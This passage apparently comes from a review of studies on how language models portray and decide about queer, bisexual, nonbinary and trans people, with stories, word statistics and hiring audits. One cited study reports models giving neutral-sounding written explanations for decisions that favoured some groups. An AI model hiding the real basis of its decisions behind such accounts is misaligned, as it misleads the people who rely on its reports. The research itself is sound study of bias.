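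Sosto and colleagues suggest that safety training may be responsible. Some of their prompts are easily completed with an insult. DeepSeek R1, for example, completed "The individual often behaves like a" with "fool". A model trained to avoid insulting minorities may avoid such a word when the prompt names an identity but still use it when the prompt names none. The closed models also used a narrower vocabulary for queer-marked subjects, which fits this explanation. But the researchers did not compare models before and after safety training, so they could not test it.

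Naming a majority identity also changed the completions. Sosto and colleagues compared word frequencies in the three sets, using a measure that runs from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for completely different ones. The two marked sets differed from each other by 0.39, but each differed from the unmarked set by about 0.60. By this measure, completions for phrases like "the heterosexual employee" were closer to those for phrases like "the bisexual employee" than to those for phrases like "the employee". The unmarked set's smaller size may explain part of its difference from the other two, because small samples contain fewer of the rarer words.

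One likely reason is that people usually write "heterosexual" when sexuality is already the topic. When GPT-4o completed a sentence about how a classmate had earned a living, it wrote "prostitute" for an allosexual classmate (one who experiences sexual attraction) and "teacher" for a classmate with no such label. The word "norm" appeared only in completions about subjects labeled as non-queer, and "normal" was similarly among the keywords for heterosexual people.

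The unmarked prompts therefore don't measure what a model associates with heterosexual people, and researchers who use them as a stand-in may mistake the effect of naming any identity for a bias against a minority. Sosto and colleagues avoid that mistake, but they also conclude that language models amplify these norms, which their experiment can't establish because it includes no completions written by people.

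### Why sentiment and regard are not competence

Sentiment scores miss most of what a competence rating measures. In examples that Sosto and colleagues print, "teacher", "writer" and "prostitute" all receive a sentiment score of exactly 0, though people associate those occupations with very different levels of status and ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash's most frequent completion was "leader" for unmarked subjects and "person" for queer-marked ones, and the loss of a competence word in such a case might not show up in sentiment scores at all.

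Regard scores vary with occupation. The scoring tool rated the sentence with "teacher" as 96% positive and the one with "prostitute" as 99% negative. But regard combines several kinds of judgment. "Fool" and "kill" both produced strongly negative regard, though the first suggests low competence and the second low warmth. The tool also gave 95% negative regard to a sentence in which a genderqueer person behaves like an "androgynous", a word that implies neither low competence nor low warmth. A low regard score could therefore reflect a belief that someone is incapable, a belief that they are dangerous, or the tool's tendency to score gender nonconformity negatively.

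Counting occupations and other competence words in the completions would give a measure closer to the ratings. The frequent words give some indication of what that count might show, since "leader" was more typical of unmarked subjects than of either marked kind. If that pattern holds more generally, naming heterosexuality may also make a subject seem somewhat less competent.

### Which orientation do models assume?

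Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four chatbots to invent profiles of people, including their politics, religion and sexual orientation. When the prompt gave only a name, very few of the profiles were heterosexual, though most should have been if the models assumed heterosexuality. GPT-4o mini made 7% of the people with male names heterosexual, 60% gay and 33% bisexual. For female names, it made 10.6% heterosexual, 89.4% bisexual and none lesbian. The other three models, from Anthropic, Meta and Cohere, also gave most people a minority orientation.

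The share of people the models made heterosexual varied more when the prompt stated a gender, ethnicity or generation instead of a name. Cohere's Command R+ made 74% of men heterosexual but only 38% of women. All four models made nearly every Baby Boomer heterosexual, while GPT-4o mini made none of its Millennials heterosexual.

The models could still have a heterosexual default despite these figures. The prompt asked for a sexual orientation, and people who state one in a short profile are probably less often heterosexual than people in general, because heterosexuality is usually assumed. Training that encourages diverse answers could also lower the share of heterosexual profiles, and the models made most of the people politically liberal too. A fairer test would leave orientation out of the request and check whether the models give a character called James a wife or a husband.

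### Whose identity becomes an explanation

People don't usually attribute someone's troubles to being straight. *CompAlssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots treat identities differently in this way. The researchers took social media posts by people in distress, none of which mentioned the writer's identity, and added one sentence at the start, such as "I'm straight" or "I'm bisexual". Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-4o mini, answered each version. The study covered four majority identities and nine minority ones, including gay, lesbian, bisexual and trans.

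In one case, a model replied to a post by someone who was worried about how their husband would react to their suicidal thoughts. When the post began "I'm straight", the reply mentioned "shame about your emotions". When it began "I'm bisexual", the reply contained almost the same sentence but mentioned "shame about your bisexuality", although the writer had described no such feeling.

Across the two main sets of posts, 17% and 26% of replies referred to a minority identity, but about 2% referred to a majority identity. Most of these references were harmless or possibly helpful, such as the number of an LGBTQ+ helpline. Replies that blamed the distress on the identity were much rarer. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in 4.6% and 8.7% of its replies to people with minority identities, compared with 0.5% and 0.3% for people with majority identities. Phi-4-mini almost never did. Immigrants received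 replies of this kind most often, so the averages don't give the rate for bisexual people.

This unequal treatment is sometimes reasonable, because discrimination does contribute to distress among minorities and a counsellor should consider it. Goel and colleagues object to models presenting discrimination as the cause when the writer hasn't. They also tried a second set of instructions, written with a clinician, on how to acknowledge what people disclose and assess their safety. Under those instructions, fewer than 1% of replies in either set blamed a minority identity for the distress, but the models also mentioned the person's identity less often.

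## What models write about these groups

People rarely ask a chatbot to rate social groups, but they do ask for stories, letters and advice. Ostrow and Lopez therefore also had their three models write fiction, a use that the companies behind the models advertise. The prompts did not mention society or stereotypes.

The researchers used five prompts. Two asked the model to write a story about a character from a named group or to describe such a character. The other three asked it to imagine a person from the group and describe them, to do so without naming the identity, or to describe itself as if it were that person. The researchers say they ran each prompt five times and collected 50 texts per group, although five runs of five prompts would give only 25 from each model. GPT, which had never refused to give a rating, refused some of these requests. GPT and LLaMA refused most often when asked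 about lesbians, and Gemini when asked about heterosexual people.

### Odds ratios

The most frequent words were much the same for every group. Characters had eyes and hair and lived in villages and towns, and "love" was the commonest word in GPT's and Gemini's texts about gay, lesbian and bisexual characters. To find what set the groups apart, the researchers used an odds ratio, which compares how readily a word turns up in two sets of texts. If a word makes up *a* of the *n* words in one set and *b* of the *m* words in the other, then

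odds ratio = (*a* / (*n* − *a*)) / (*b* / (*m* − *b*)).

Suppose "courage" accounts for 20 of 1,000 words in stories about bakers and 5 of 1,000 in stories about bankers. The odds ratio is (20/980)/(5/995), or about 4.1. A word that appears only four times in one set and once in the other also has a ratio of about 4, so a single story can move a word up the list. That may be why GPT's most distinctive word for men was "dragon".

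Ostrow compared women, men and nonbinary people with one another, and did the same for the four sexual orientations. A word is therefore distinctive of bisexual characters only relative to gay, lesbian and heterosexual ones. The published paper instead describes comparing each group with text about no particular group, but its lists contain the same words.

However, the lists of words for gay men and bisexual people in Gemini's and LLaMA's stories are swapped between the thesis and the paper. The thesis is probably right, since "messy" is applied to bisexual people in the paper's own discussion too. Still, it would be unwise to draw conclusions about either group from these lists.

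The researchers then sorted the distinctive words into warmth, competence and other, as they had sorted the survey keywords. At most a quarter of the words for any group concerned warmth or competence, and warmth words outnumbered competence words for most groups. Ostrow and Lopez report that the relative shares of competence words still followed the survey, though less closely than in the earlier tasks. For example, GPT had rated heterosexual people second only to men on competence, but few of its distinctive words for them concerned warmth or competence. The word counts are therefore weak evidence that the models portrayed bisexual and nonbinary characters as less competent.

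### A carpenter and a painter

Ostrow and Lopez found a clearer pattern when they read the stories, in which nonbinary, bisexual and lesbian characters often suffered because of who they were. The words they cite for this theme, "challenges", "justice" and "messy", don't establish it. In the stories printed in the thesis, "messy" describes a woman's hair bun, and two women care about social justice. "Challenges" is also on GPT's longer lists for women and heterosexual people.

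The stories themselves are better evidence, but the thesis prints only nine, and none is about a lesbian. Ostrow and Lopez attribute the phrase "discrimination and marginalization" to a lesbian character, but in the thesis it appears in LLaMA's description of itself as a bisexual woman. They also did not count how many stories involved hardship.

In Gemini's story about a bisexual character, Elara is "the best carpenter in the village" and builds houses, furniture and boats. She secretly loves Anya, the village elder's daughter. After a travelling bard describes a distant land that accepts such couples, Elara carves wooden birds with hidden messages about their love and leaves them in the marketplace. The elders call her "a deviant, a threat to the village's morals". Anya withdraws, fearing for her family's reputation, and Elara packs her tools and leaves.

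GPT's nonbinary character, Alex, is a skilled painter in another village among forests. The villagers whisper about Alex, who feels isolated until Riley, a genderfluid travelling bard who has had similar experiences, arrives and befriends Alex. Alex begins to paint with new passion, people come from distant lands to admire the work, and the village that had shunned Alex celebrates "a visionary artist".

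Both characters are competent. Elara is skilful, independent and decisive, all traits on the competence list, whereas the survey's respondents called bisexual people indecisive. Both characters are also affectionate, but their neighbours exclude them despite their talent. A reader of many such stories might come to think of bisexual and nonbinary people as gifted outcasts, a stereotype that the competence ratings didn't measure.

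The plot of Alex's story comes almost entirely from Alex being nonbinary. For the same prompt, GPT wrote a story about a woman, Emily, who also lives in a village beside a forest. She helps a wounded unicorn, receives the gift of healing, and treats people who come from distant lands. Nobody shuns her, and the plot doesn't depend on her being a woman. In LLaMA's story about a man, an accountant takes up rock climbing.

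Elara loves one woman, and her story would need no changes if the prompt had asked for a lesbian instead of a bisexual woman. Gemini seems to have written a general story about forbidden love between women.

### Identity in everyday settings

A fairy tale needs trouble, and a model may base it on the one fact it has about the hero. *Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025, revised 2026) uses settings with less need for drama. It covers conversations about housing, medical care, work and everyday life, as well as a setting about recommendation letters.

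The researchers tested four open models: gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5-35B. Each setting had six prompts. In half of them the model played a person with a given identity, and in the other half it played someone dealing with that person, such as a doctor or landlord. The identity was unmarked ("a woman"), marked as non-queer ("a straight woman") or marked as queer ("a lesbian"). The researchers generated 100 outputs for each version of a prompt, for a total of 18,600 texts per model in each setting, and then removed the identity terms.

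When asked about the coming holidays, for example, Gemma wrote about ageing parents and a small family gathering when playing a cisgender man. When playing a gay man, it wrote a complaint about an aunt who had asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend". Ghosal and colleagues stress that neither answer is a problem on its own. They object when a model keeps bringing up identity for one group but writes about other topics for everyone else.

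The twenty queer phrases covered trans, nonbinary, genderqueer, gay, lesbian and queer people, but not bisexual people. The researchers pooled all twenty, so the results don't show how the models treated nonbinary people in particular.

### Can a program tell the groups apart?

Ghosal and colleagues used half of the texts to train a simple classifier, a program that sorts texts by the words in them, and tested it on the other half. The table shows the share of each group's texts that it identified correctly in two of the five settings.

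| Setting and model | Queer | Marked non-queer | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life, Gemma | 94% | 83% | 76% |
| Everyday life, Llama | 94% | 91% | 83% |
| Everyday life, gpt-oss | 79% | 48% | 34% |
| Everyday life, Qwen | 81% | 66% | 33% |
| Recommendation, Gemma | 92% | 67% | 62% |
| Recommendation, Llama | 89% | 79% | 79% |
| Recommendation, gpt-oss | 87% | 38% | 40% |
| Recommendation, Qwen | 73% | 41% | 84% |

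The classifier recognised queer texts more often than either of the other two kinds in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and setting. The exceptions were Llama's medical conversations and Qwen's recommendation texts.

However, there were twenty queer phrases, nine marked non-queer ones and only three unmarked ones, and Ghosal and colleagues describe no correction for this. A classifier trained on mostly queer texts can learn to guess "queer" when a text is ambiguous. One that always guessed "queer" would identify every queer text and none of the others. The average of the three percentages is a fairer measure, because pure guessing would give about 33% whatever the mix. That average ranges from 52% for gpt-oss on housing to 89% for Llama on everyday life. The three kinds of text clearly differ, but it is less certain that the queer ones are the easiest to recognise.

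### Topic divergence

A classifier can succeed by picking up trivial habits of wording, so the researchers also compared what the texts were about. A topic-modelling program grouped similar texts together, and the researchers worked out what share of each identity group's texts fell under each topic. Topic divergence is the distance between two such sets of shares. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets and *M* is their average, it is

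JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*),

where KL(*P*, *M*) is the sum over topics of *P* × log(*P*/*M*). With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for groups that have no topic in common.

In an invented example with two topics, one group's texts are 50% about family conflict and 50% about travel, while the other group's are 10% about family conflict and 90% about travel. The average shares are 30% and 70%. The two KL terms are about 0.13 and 0.17, and the divergence is their average, about 0.15.

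Queer texts diverged from both unmarked and marked non-queer texts for every model in every setting. The differences were statistically significant, but with so many texts, even a small divergence would be. The scores also can't be used to rank the models or settings, because the program found a new set of topics for each combination of model and setting.

Texts about queer people mentioned pronouns and misgendering (referring to someone as the wrong gender) more often than other texts did. Medical conversations with queer patients were disproportionately about sexual health or transition, while those with other patients covered a wider range of complaints. Ghosal and colleagues compare this to "trans broken arm syndrome", in which doctors ask trans patients about their gender during visits for something else.

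The workplace results bear more directly on competence. The words most typical of Llama's conversations with or as queer employees included "inclusive", "identity", "diversity" and "comfortable". For marked non-queer employees, they included "specifications", "deliverable", "accuracy" and "software". The first list doesn't imply that queer employees do their jobs badly, but if talk about identity replaces talk about the job, less of their description concerns competence. In Nicolas and Caliskan's terms, representativeness falls while direction may stay the same, and a rating from 1 to 5 would not detect that change.

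### What readers noticed

Ghosal and colleagues also asked people to guess who was speaking. They took 204 everyday conversations each from Gemma and Llama, half of them from queer prompts, and had three LGBTQ+ readers rate each one from "definitely non-queer" to "definitely queer". They assumed that some texts give no clue, so that readers guess as if tossing a coin, and estimated how many such texts there were. If *p* is the share without a clue and *θ* is the chance that a reader recognises a clue as queer, all three readers should answer "queer" for this share of the queer texts:

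(1 − *p*)*θ*³ + *p*/8.

The estimates were *p* = 0.62 for Gemma and 0.26 for Llama, with *θ* close to 1 for both, so 38% of Gemma's queer texts and 74% of Llama's revealed the identity even without the identity terms. By the formula, all three readers would agree on "queer" for about 45% and 77% of the texts. The researchers counted "undecided" as "queer". The opposite choice lowers the shares of revealing texts only slightly, to 37% and 70%, but it changes the results for non-queer texts, which are too unstable to interpret.

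A text can reveal a character's identity without being sad or narrow. A man who mentions his boyfriend reveals his orientation just as a man who mentions his wife does, and "partner" was among the typical words for queer people in several settings. A model that avoided all such clues would write gay characters who never mention the people they love. The reader study therefore measures how visible an identity is, and only the topics and word lists show how often it appears alongside conflict.

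### Recommendation letters

Of the five settings, recommendation letters come closest to a test of competence, because they are meant to describe how able someone is. Ghosal and colleagues call them a partial exception because texts about all three identity groups shared many topics and themes. They conclude that models can avoid treating queer people as different.

The paper's scores support this claim less well than its reading of the topics does. For Gemma and Qwen, the recommendation letters about queer students were about equally far from the unmarked and the marked non-queer letters. That doesn't show that the distances were small, and both were statistically significant. By the average of the classifier's three percentages, the letters were the hardest setting to sort only for Gemma.

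The typical words are only limited evidence that the models praise queer students for enduring things and other students for achieving them. "Resilience" was typical of queer students for Gemma and Llama, while "honors" was typical of unmarked students for Gemma, as were "excelling" and "adept" for gpt-oss. But "mediocre" was also typical of unmarked students for Llama, and "shortcomings" for Qwen. Many of these words may not come from letters, because only two of the six prompts asked for one. In the other four, a student requested a letter, gave thanks for one or complained about a refusal, or a professor explained a refusal.

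The study therefore leaves open whether models describe queer students as less competent. Scoring only the letters for ability, achievement and warmth would test this directly. There is some reason to expect a difference, since Ostrow notes that Wan and colleagues (2023) found gender stereotypes in reference letters models wrote for women and men.

### What trans and nonbinary people object to

Researchers usually decide for themselves which outputs are harmful. Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, asked the people concerned. They surveyed more than a hundred trans and nonbinary Americans and held five workshops with twenty experts from the same community, then sorted the harms into five categories:

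| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping or erasing trans and nonbinary people |
| Interpersonal | Giving unsafe medical advice |
| Quality of service | Failing to understand the community's language |
| Social system | Spreading misinformation |
| Allocative | Limiting access to work or healthcare |

More than half of the harmful behaviours they identified were representational. They discuss the stereotypes that trans and nonbinary people are thin and white, but none about lacking ability. Several of their other categories fit the Edinburgh stories, including too much attention to negative experiences, identity and transition. One participant wanted "nice cute stories where trans folks aren't dying", but agreed that the community's problems deserve discussion. Of 104 respondents, 59 said that a character's transition should be the focus of creative writing less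 than half the time, and only five said more than half.

Participants also objected to what disability activists call inspiration porn, which presents people as inspiring merely for living with their identity. The story of Alex the painter comes close to this, as Alex ends it as "a beacon of hope for other nonbinary individuals". "Beacon" was one of GPT's most distinctive words for nonbinary characters. One expert said that such images leave no room to "be imperfect", so even a flattering portrayal of competence can be a burden.

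Respondents expected many of these harms without having experienced them. Only 13 of 110 reported a bad experience with a language model on these topics, and another 31 were unsure. But Ungless and colleagues saw some of the behaviour themselves. When they asked a model for five storylines about a transgender man called Alex, all five were about his identity, whereas none were when they left out the word "transgender".

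They followed this with a small trial of five models, using 972 creative-writing prompts and Gemini Pro as the judge. ChatGPT, Olmo and two Gemini models were more likely to dwell on negative experiences of gender when the character was trans or nonbinary. No model focused on transition in more than 20% of its responses about transgender characters, which is within what most respondents wanted. The researchers call the trial a "toy example", and people checked only about 2% of the judge's labels. An automatic judge may also miss a lot. *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter*, a study of how two models answered real questions about trans identity, found mostly supportive answers, but also hostility so subtle that trans readers had to draw on their own knowledge to interpret it.

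### Is hardship realistic?

These stories can be defended as true to life, and Ghosal and colleagues partly agree. They cite evidence that queer people in India face more workplace discrimination than others, and say that a model asked about discrimination should reflect this. A writing assistant that gave every gay character an untroubled life would also be misleading. Naming an identity in a prompt suggests that it matters, so someone who asks for "a story about a bisexual character" may well want a story about bisexuality.

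A collection of stories can be unrealistic even if each story is plausible. Ungless and colleagues distinguish harms found in a single response, such as a slur, from harms that appear only across many responses. Exile is a reasonable plot for one story about a bisexual character, such as Elara's. If most bisexual characters are exiled, readers learn nothing about the rest of bisexual people's lives, most of which has little to do with condemnation by elders. Discrimination may be common, but people don't necessarily mention it when a friend asks about the holidays.

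This reply is most convincing for neutral settings. A patient's identity rarely explains a headache, and an employee's identity has no bearing on whether a report is late. The reply is weaker for fiction, where readers expect conflict and the prompt gives only one detail about the character. The hardship in the Edinburgh stories, which are fiction, is therefore less surprising than the talk of identity and diversity in Llama's office conversations.

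Neither side can yet say how much hardship is too much. Judging accuracy would require knowing how often discrimination comes up in queer people's ordinary conversations, and the respondents' wishes about transition don't settle how often a story should include prejudice. Ostrow and Lopez conclude that models amplify representational harms in creative writing, but like Sosto and colleagues, they had no human writing for comparison, so they can't show amplification.

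## Whether the ratings carry over to decisions and to readers

A language model can report that society thinks poorly of nonbinary people and still recommend hiring one. People can show the opposite pattern. In a German experiment, participants rated applicants who asked to be addressed in gender-neutral terms as no less competent than other applicants, but hired them less often than applicants who asked to be called "Mr."

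### A job application in Germany

Dörr and colleagues showed each participant a short advertisement for an IT consultant, a job that people associate with men, and an email from one applicant. In one version of the email, the applicant asked to be called "Mr. Müller" and he/him, and in another "Ms. Müller" and she/her. In the gender-neutral version, the applicant asked readers to use the full name and no pronouns, because German has no established gender-neutral pronoun. The fourth version contained no request. Participants decided whether to hire the applicant, wrote a reply and an email to a colleague, and then rated the applicant's competence and warmth from 1 to 5.

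The researchers ran a pre-experiment with 248 people, mostly young, left-leaning women, whom they recruited through university mailing lists and social media. These participants hired 81% of the applicants who asked for gender-neutral address, 72% of those who asked for masculine address and 68% of those who asked for feminine address. These differences could easily be due to chance. But participants misgendered the applicants who asked for gender-neutral address more often, in 15% of replies and 25% of emails to the colleague, compared with less than 6% for the other two groups.

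Dörr and colleagues suspected that such a sample would hide discrimination. For the main experiment, whose plan the journal approved in advance, they recruited 1,275 German adults with quotas for gender and party preference. This time the applicant had a gender-neutral name, such as Alex, in every version.

| Request in the email | Hired | Competence | Warmth | Misgendered in at least one email |
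|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-neutral | 67.3% | 4.18 | 3.93 | 54.2% |
| Feminine | 68.0% | 4.15 | 4.00 | 18.2% |
| Masculine | 77.2% | 4.20 | 4.00 | 3.9% |
| None | 79.6% | 4.18 | 4.14 | Not applicable |

Participants hired 67% of the applicants who made the gender-neutral request (226 hired, 110 rejected) and 77% of those who made the masculine request (240 hired, 71 rejected). The odds ratio of 0.61 is a small effect by the usual standards of psychology, though a ten-point drop in the chance of getting a job would matter to a real applicant. The difference was statistically significant, but not after the researchers excluded participants who had misjudged the applicant's gender identity.

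Applicants who asked for "Ms." did almost as badly, with an odds ratio of 0.63, so the penalty was not specific to nonbinary people. But 41% of participants assumed that the applicant was trans, perhaps because they took the gender-neutral names for men's names, so the cause of the penalty in this group is unclear. Making a request did little harm in itself, since applicants who asked for "Mr." did nearly as well as those who made no request.

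The 54% misgendering figure includes gendered nouns, such as the masculine forms that German speakers often use for everyone. Without those nouns, it falls to 38%. About a third of the participants who misgendered an applicant said they would not correct it given the chance.

### Why the average ratings missed it

The average competence ratings for the gender-neutral and masculine requests differed by 0.02, so anyone who had seen only those ratings would have predicted no discrimination.

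The averages were so close partly because participants' opposite reactions cancelled out. Dörr and colleagues measured openness to nonbinary gender with twelve statements, such as "There are more than two gender categories". Among people one standard deviation below the average in openness, the odds of hiring the masculine-request applicant were 2.6 times the odds of hiring the gender-neutral one. Among people one standard deviation above the average, the odds did not clearly differ. The less open participants also rated gender-neutral applicants lower on competence and warmth, while the more open ones rated them somewhat higher. Opposite ratings of bisexual women and men cancel out in a similar way in the Swedish surveys.

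Dörr and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs about gender drove the discrimination, rather than a stereotype everyone shares. They also tested whether employers reject people whose supposed traits don't match the job. Participants' overall sense of whether the applicant suited the job helped explain their decisions, but a mismatch in competence and warmth did not. In their written answers, some participants described nonbinary applicants as disruptive and worried about clients or the team, concerns they could have even about an applicant they considered fully able to do the work.

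The experiment does not show that competence stereotypes are harmless. Participants rated the applicant after deciding, so they may have adjusted their ratings to fit the decision. They also rated one applicant whose qualifications they had read, whereas respondents to the Edinburgh survey were asked how society sees nonbinary people in general. The hiring was simulated, although 60% of participants had some experience of selecting staff. Among those participants the gap was 64% versus 75%, similar to the overall result but not statistically significant on its own.

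### What models decide about nonbinary people

The first large test of such decisions on a language model found a bias in favour of nonbinary people. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) gave Claude 2.0, a model from their own company, Anthropic, 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, including job offers, loans, visas and parole. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person. In one, a firm must decide whether to hire a junior accountant with excellent references but little experience. They changed only the person's age, race and gender (male, female or non-binary), which produced 9,450 prompts.

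They measured bias by comparing the model's probability of answering "yes", *p*, for different people. They converted each probability into log odds,

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

and estimated how far each characteristic moved this number from its value for a 60-year-old white man. A score of 0 means no difference. If the model said "yes" to that man half the time, a score of +1 would raise the probability for someone else to 73%.

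The scores were positive for nonbinary people, women and all the non-white groups, and negative for people over 60. The advantage for nonbinary people was larger when the prompt stated their gender than when it gave only a name. Rewriting the prompts in other styles changed the size of the biases but mostly not their direction. Adding a statement that discrimination was illegal, or an instruction to ignore demographic details, removed most of the difference.

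Favouring one applicant disadvantages the others, so favourable bias is also discrimination. Tamkin and colleagues leave open how much of it a developer should remove, since people disagree about affirmative action. They suggest that the bias may come from training against racism and sexism that generalised too far, or from unusual preferences among the people who rated the model's answers during training, but they could not test either explanation.

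Nobody asked Claude 2.0 the Edinburgh questions, so its decisions can't be compared with its own competence ratings. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026), a paper based on a 2024 thesis, allows a closer comparison. It tested seven models, including GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 7B, which Ostrow and Lopez also used, though the exact versions may differ. The researchers took 120 real résumés and put one of 25 gender-neutral names on each, followed by "he/him", "she/her" or "they/them". They asked the models separately how qualified each candidate was on a scale from 1 to 10, whether to hire them, and how much to pay them.

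The models generally rated the they/them candidates as the most qualified of the three. In the Edinburgh ratings, GPT had ranked nonbinary people last of seven groups on competence, and LLaMA had rated them within 0.01 of the lowest score. The contrast would make sense if those low scores described society's opinion and had little influence on how the models judged a particular résumé.

The hiring answers showed no consistent preference between they/them candidates and men. On pay, LLaMA 2 7B and Mistral favoured men over they/them candidates, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 13B did the opposite. The gap was largest for LLaMA 2 7B, which made above-average offers to men almost 16 percentage points more often. Two models that gave nonbinary people similarly low competence ratings therefore favoured opposite groups on pay.

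Pronouns are an imperfect signal that someone is nonbinary. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that the models may not have fully understood "they/them" on a résumé, and *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) notes that models often struggle with "they" because it can be singular or plural. But a model that ignored the pronouns would have given the three kinds of candidate the same scores, so the higher qualification ratings show that "they/them" had some effect. They don't establish how the models interpreted it.

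### Predicting discrimination and recommending it

The most direct way to test whether models act on what they report is to ask the same model, in separate prompts about the same people, which outcome is likely and what the outcome should be. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) did this with six models and 697 scenarios covering hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each scenario has two equally qualified people, one from a historically privileged group, usually White cisgender men, and one from a marginalized group.

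The researchers calculated how often each model treated the two people equally in its decisions, then subtracted how often it predicted equal treatment. A model that gave equal outcomes in 80% of its decisions but only 20% of its predictions would score +0.60. The average score across the six areas was +0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, +0.52 for Claude Opus 4.6 and −0.14 for GPT-5.5. In customer service, Opus predicted unequal treatment in nearly every scenario and recommended it in none.

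Asking a model how society views a group is closer to asking for the prediction than for the decision. Opus's results show that a model can describe a prejudice accurately without applying it. Conversely, a model that reports no stereotype may still make unequal choices. GPT-5.5 predicted no difference in any hiring scenario, but when the prompt told it to select one candidate, it did so in more than a third of cases instead of answering that the candidates were equal.

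In those forced choices, all six models tended to pick whichever candidate came first in the prompt. The main trial always put the privileged candidate first, so the choices had less to do with identity than they seem to. Bhargava and colleagues repeated the scenarios in the opposite order to separate the two effects. On a scale where 1 would mean always choosing the same side, Claude Sonnet's hiring choices leaned 0.80 toward the first candidate and 0.11 toward the marginalized one. Averaged over both orders, every model leaned at least slightly toward the marginalized candidate in hiring. But when the models predicted a difference between the candidates, they mostly expected the privileged one to do better, with education as the main exception.

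Nonbinary people appear in these scenarios only combined with other characteristics, such as race or class, so the results can't show how a model responds to nonbinary identity alone. The scores also depend on wording. In a simplified version of the prompts, removing the word "likely" from the prediction question lowered the score of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B from 0.51 to 0.06.

### The direction of bias is not fixed

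Tests that vary gender and race are much more common, and they give another reason not to infer decisions from ratings. All three Edinburgh models rated men as more competent than women. If hiring decisions followed those ratings, models should favor men, but most of the recent audits find that they favor women or neither.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real American job advertisements and changed only the names. GPT-3.5, the one model from 2023, advanced men 1.9 percentage points more often than women. Of the twelve later models tested for gender bias, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, and two showed no clear difference. The results for race shifted similarly, from favouring White-sounding names to favouring Black-sounding names or neither.

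Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models, but they tested only one older model. Gerszberg and colleagues tested several models of about the same age and found that nearly all their hiring results favoured women, while most of their pay results did not. The prompt and the question evidently matter as well as the model's age.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found little bias with simple prompts that told the models not to discriminate. When the prompts added a real company's name and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models gave neutral-sounding explanations for these decisions. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*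 (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller preference for women with Japanese résumés, averaging 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. The preference was clear for four models but not for Llama 3.3, and telling the models to ignore gender hardly reduced it.

The same doubts about forced choices apply here. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that models often picked one of two equally qualified candidates even when they could pick neither, and that they favoured Black and female candidates in some occupations. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit in which ties and preferences about order mattered as much as the demographic effects being measured. An audit that uses only one order can therefore get the direction of a bias wrong.

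### The missing tests of sexual orientation

None of these hiring tests varies sexual orientation, and tests that do seem to be rare, if any exist. Bhargava and colleagues list sexual orientation among the identities their results may not cover, and *PRIDE* (2025) calls bias against LGBTQIA+ identities in language models under-studied. There is therefore no evidence on whether the low competence ratings of bisexual people carry over to how models treat bisexual job applicants. The results for nonbinary people are a poor substitute, because a developer's training might give one minority an advantage but not another, and because those results differ between models and between hiring and pay.

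Bhargava and colleagues ran their six models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes that includes a section on sexual orientation. Some of the questions give enough information to settle the answer. On those, a model scores +1 if it always answers in line with the stereotype and −1 if it always answers against it. The six models scored between −0.09 and 0, which is too close to zero to show a lean either way on a sample of at most 200 questions. These questions test whether a stereotype distorts a model's reading of a short text, not how the model chooses between people or judges their ability.

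Medical studies come closer to testing decisions. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that described different patients with the same clinical details. The models recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ patients than for others, a difference that clinical guidelines did not support. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* reports a smaller effect in ten models' answers about digestive complaints. The odds that the models recommended a mental health assessment were 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women as for a comparison group, and 1.44 times as high for Black transgender men.

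These recommendations fit the stereotype that nonbinary and trans people are mentally ill, which McCarty and Burt found among Americans. That stereotype has little to do with competence, so a model might rate a group as fully capable and still recommend unneeded psychological assessments for its members.

Bias in medical advice can also mean too little care. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), the model Qwen3 advised nonbinary users to seek medical attention less often than it advised men. These users were asking for advice rather than being judged by the model, but it clearly treated them unfavourably. Such studies are still uncommon, since most research on bias in clinical uses of language models has dealt with race and with women and men, as *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* points out.

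A hiring test for sexual orientation would not be difficult to build. In one method, Castleman and colleagues signalled race and gender by giving each of two equivalent résumés an award from a professional association for a different group. An award from an association of bisexual professionals would signal orientation in the same way. The other résumé would need an award that doesn't mention identity, because few people state on a résumé that they are heterosexual, and a model might react to such an unusual statement. Researchers could present the candidates in both orders and also ask each model how competent society thinks bisexual people are, to see whether models that give lower ratings make decisions less favourable to bisexual candidates.

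### Effects on readers

A model can affect decisions without making them if people follow its advice or absorb its descriptions of a group. Ostrow and Lopez's concern about representational harm depends largely on this effect, but their experiments measure only the model's output.

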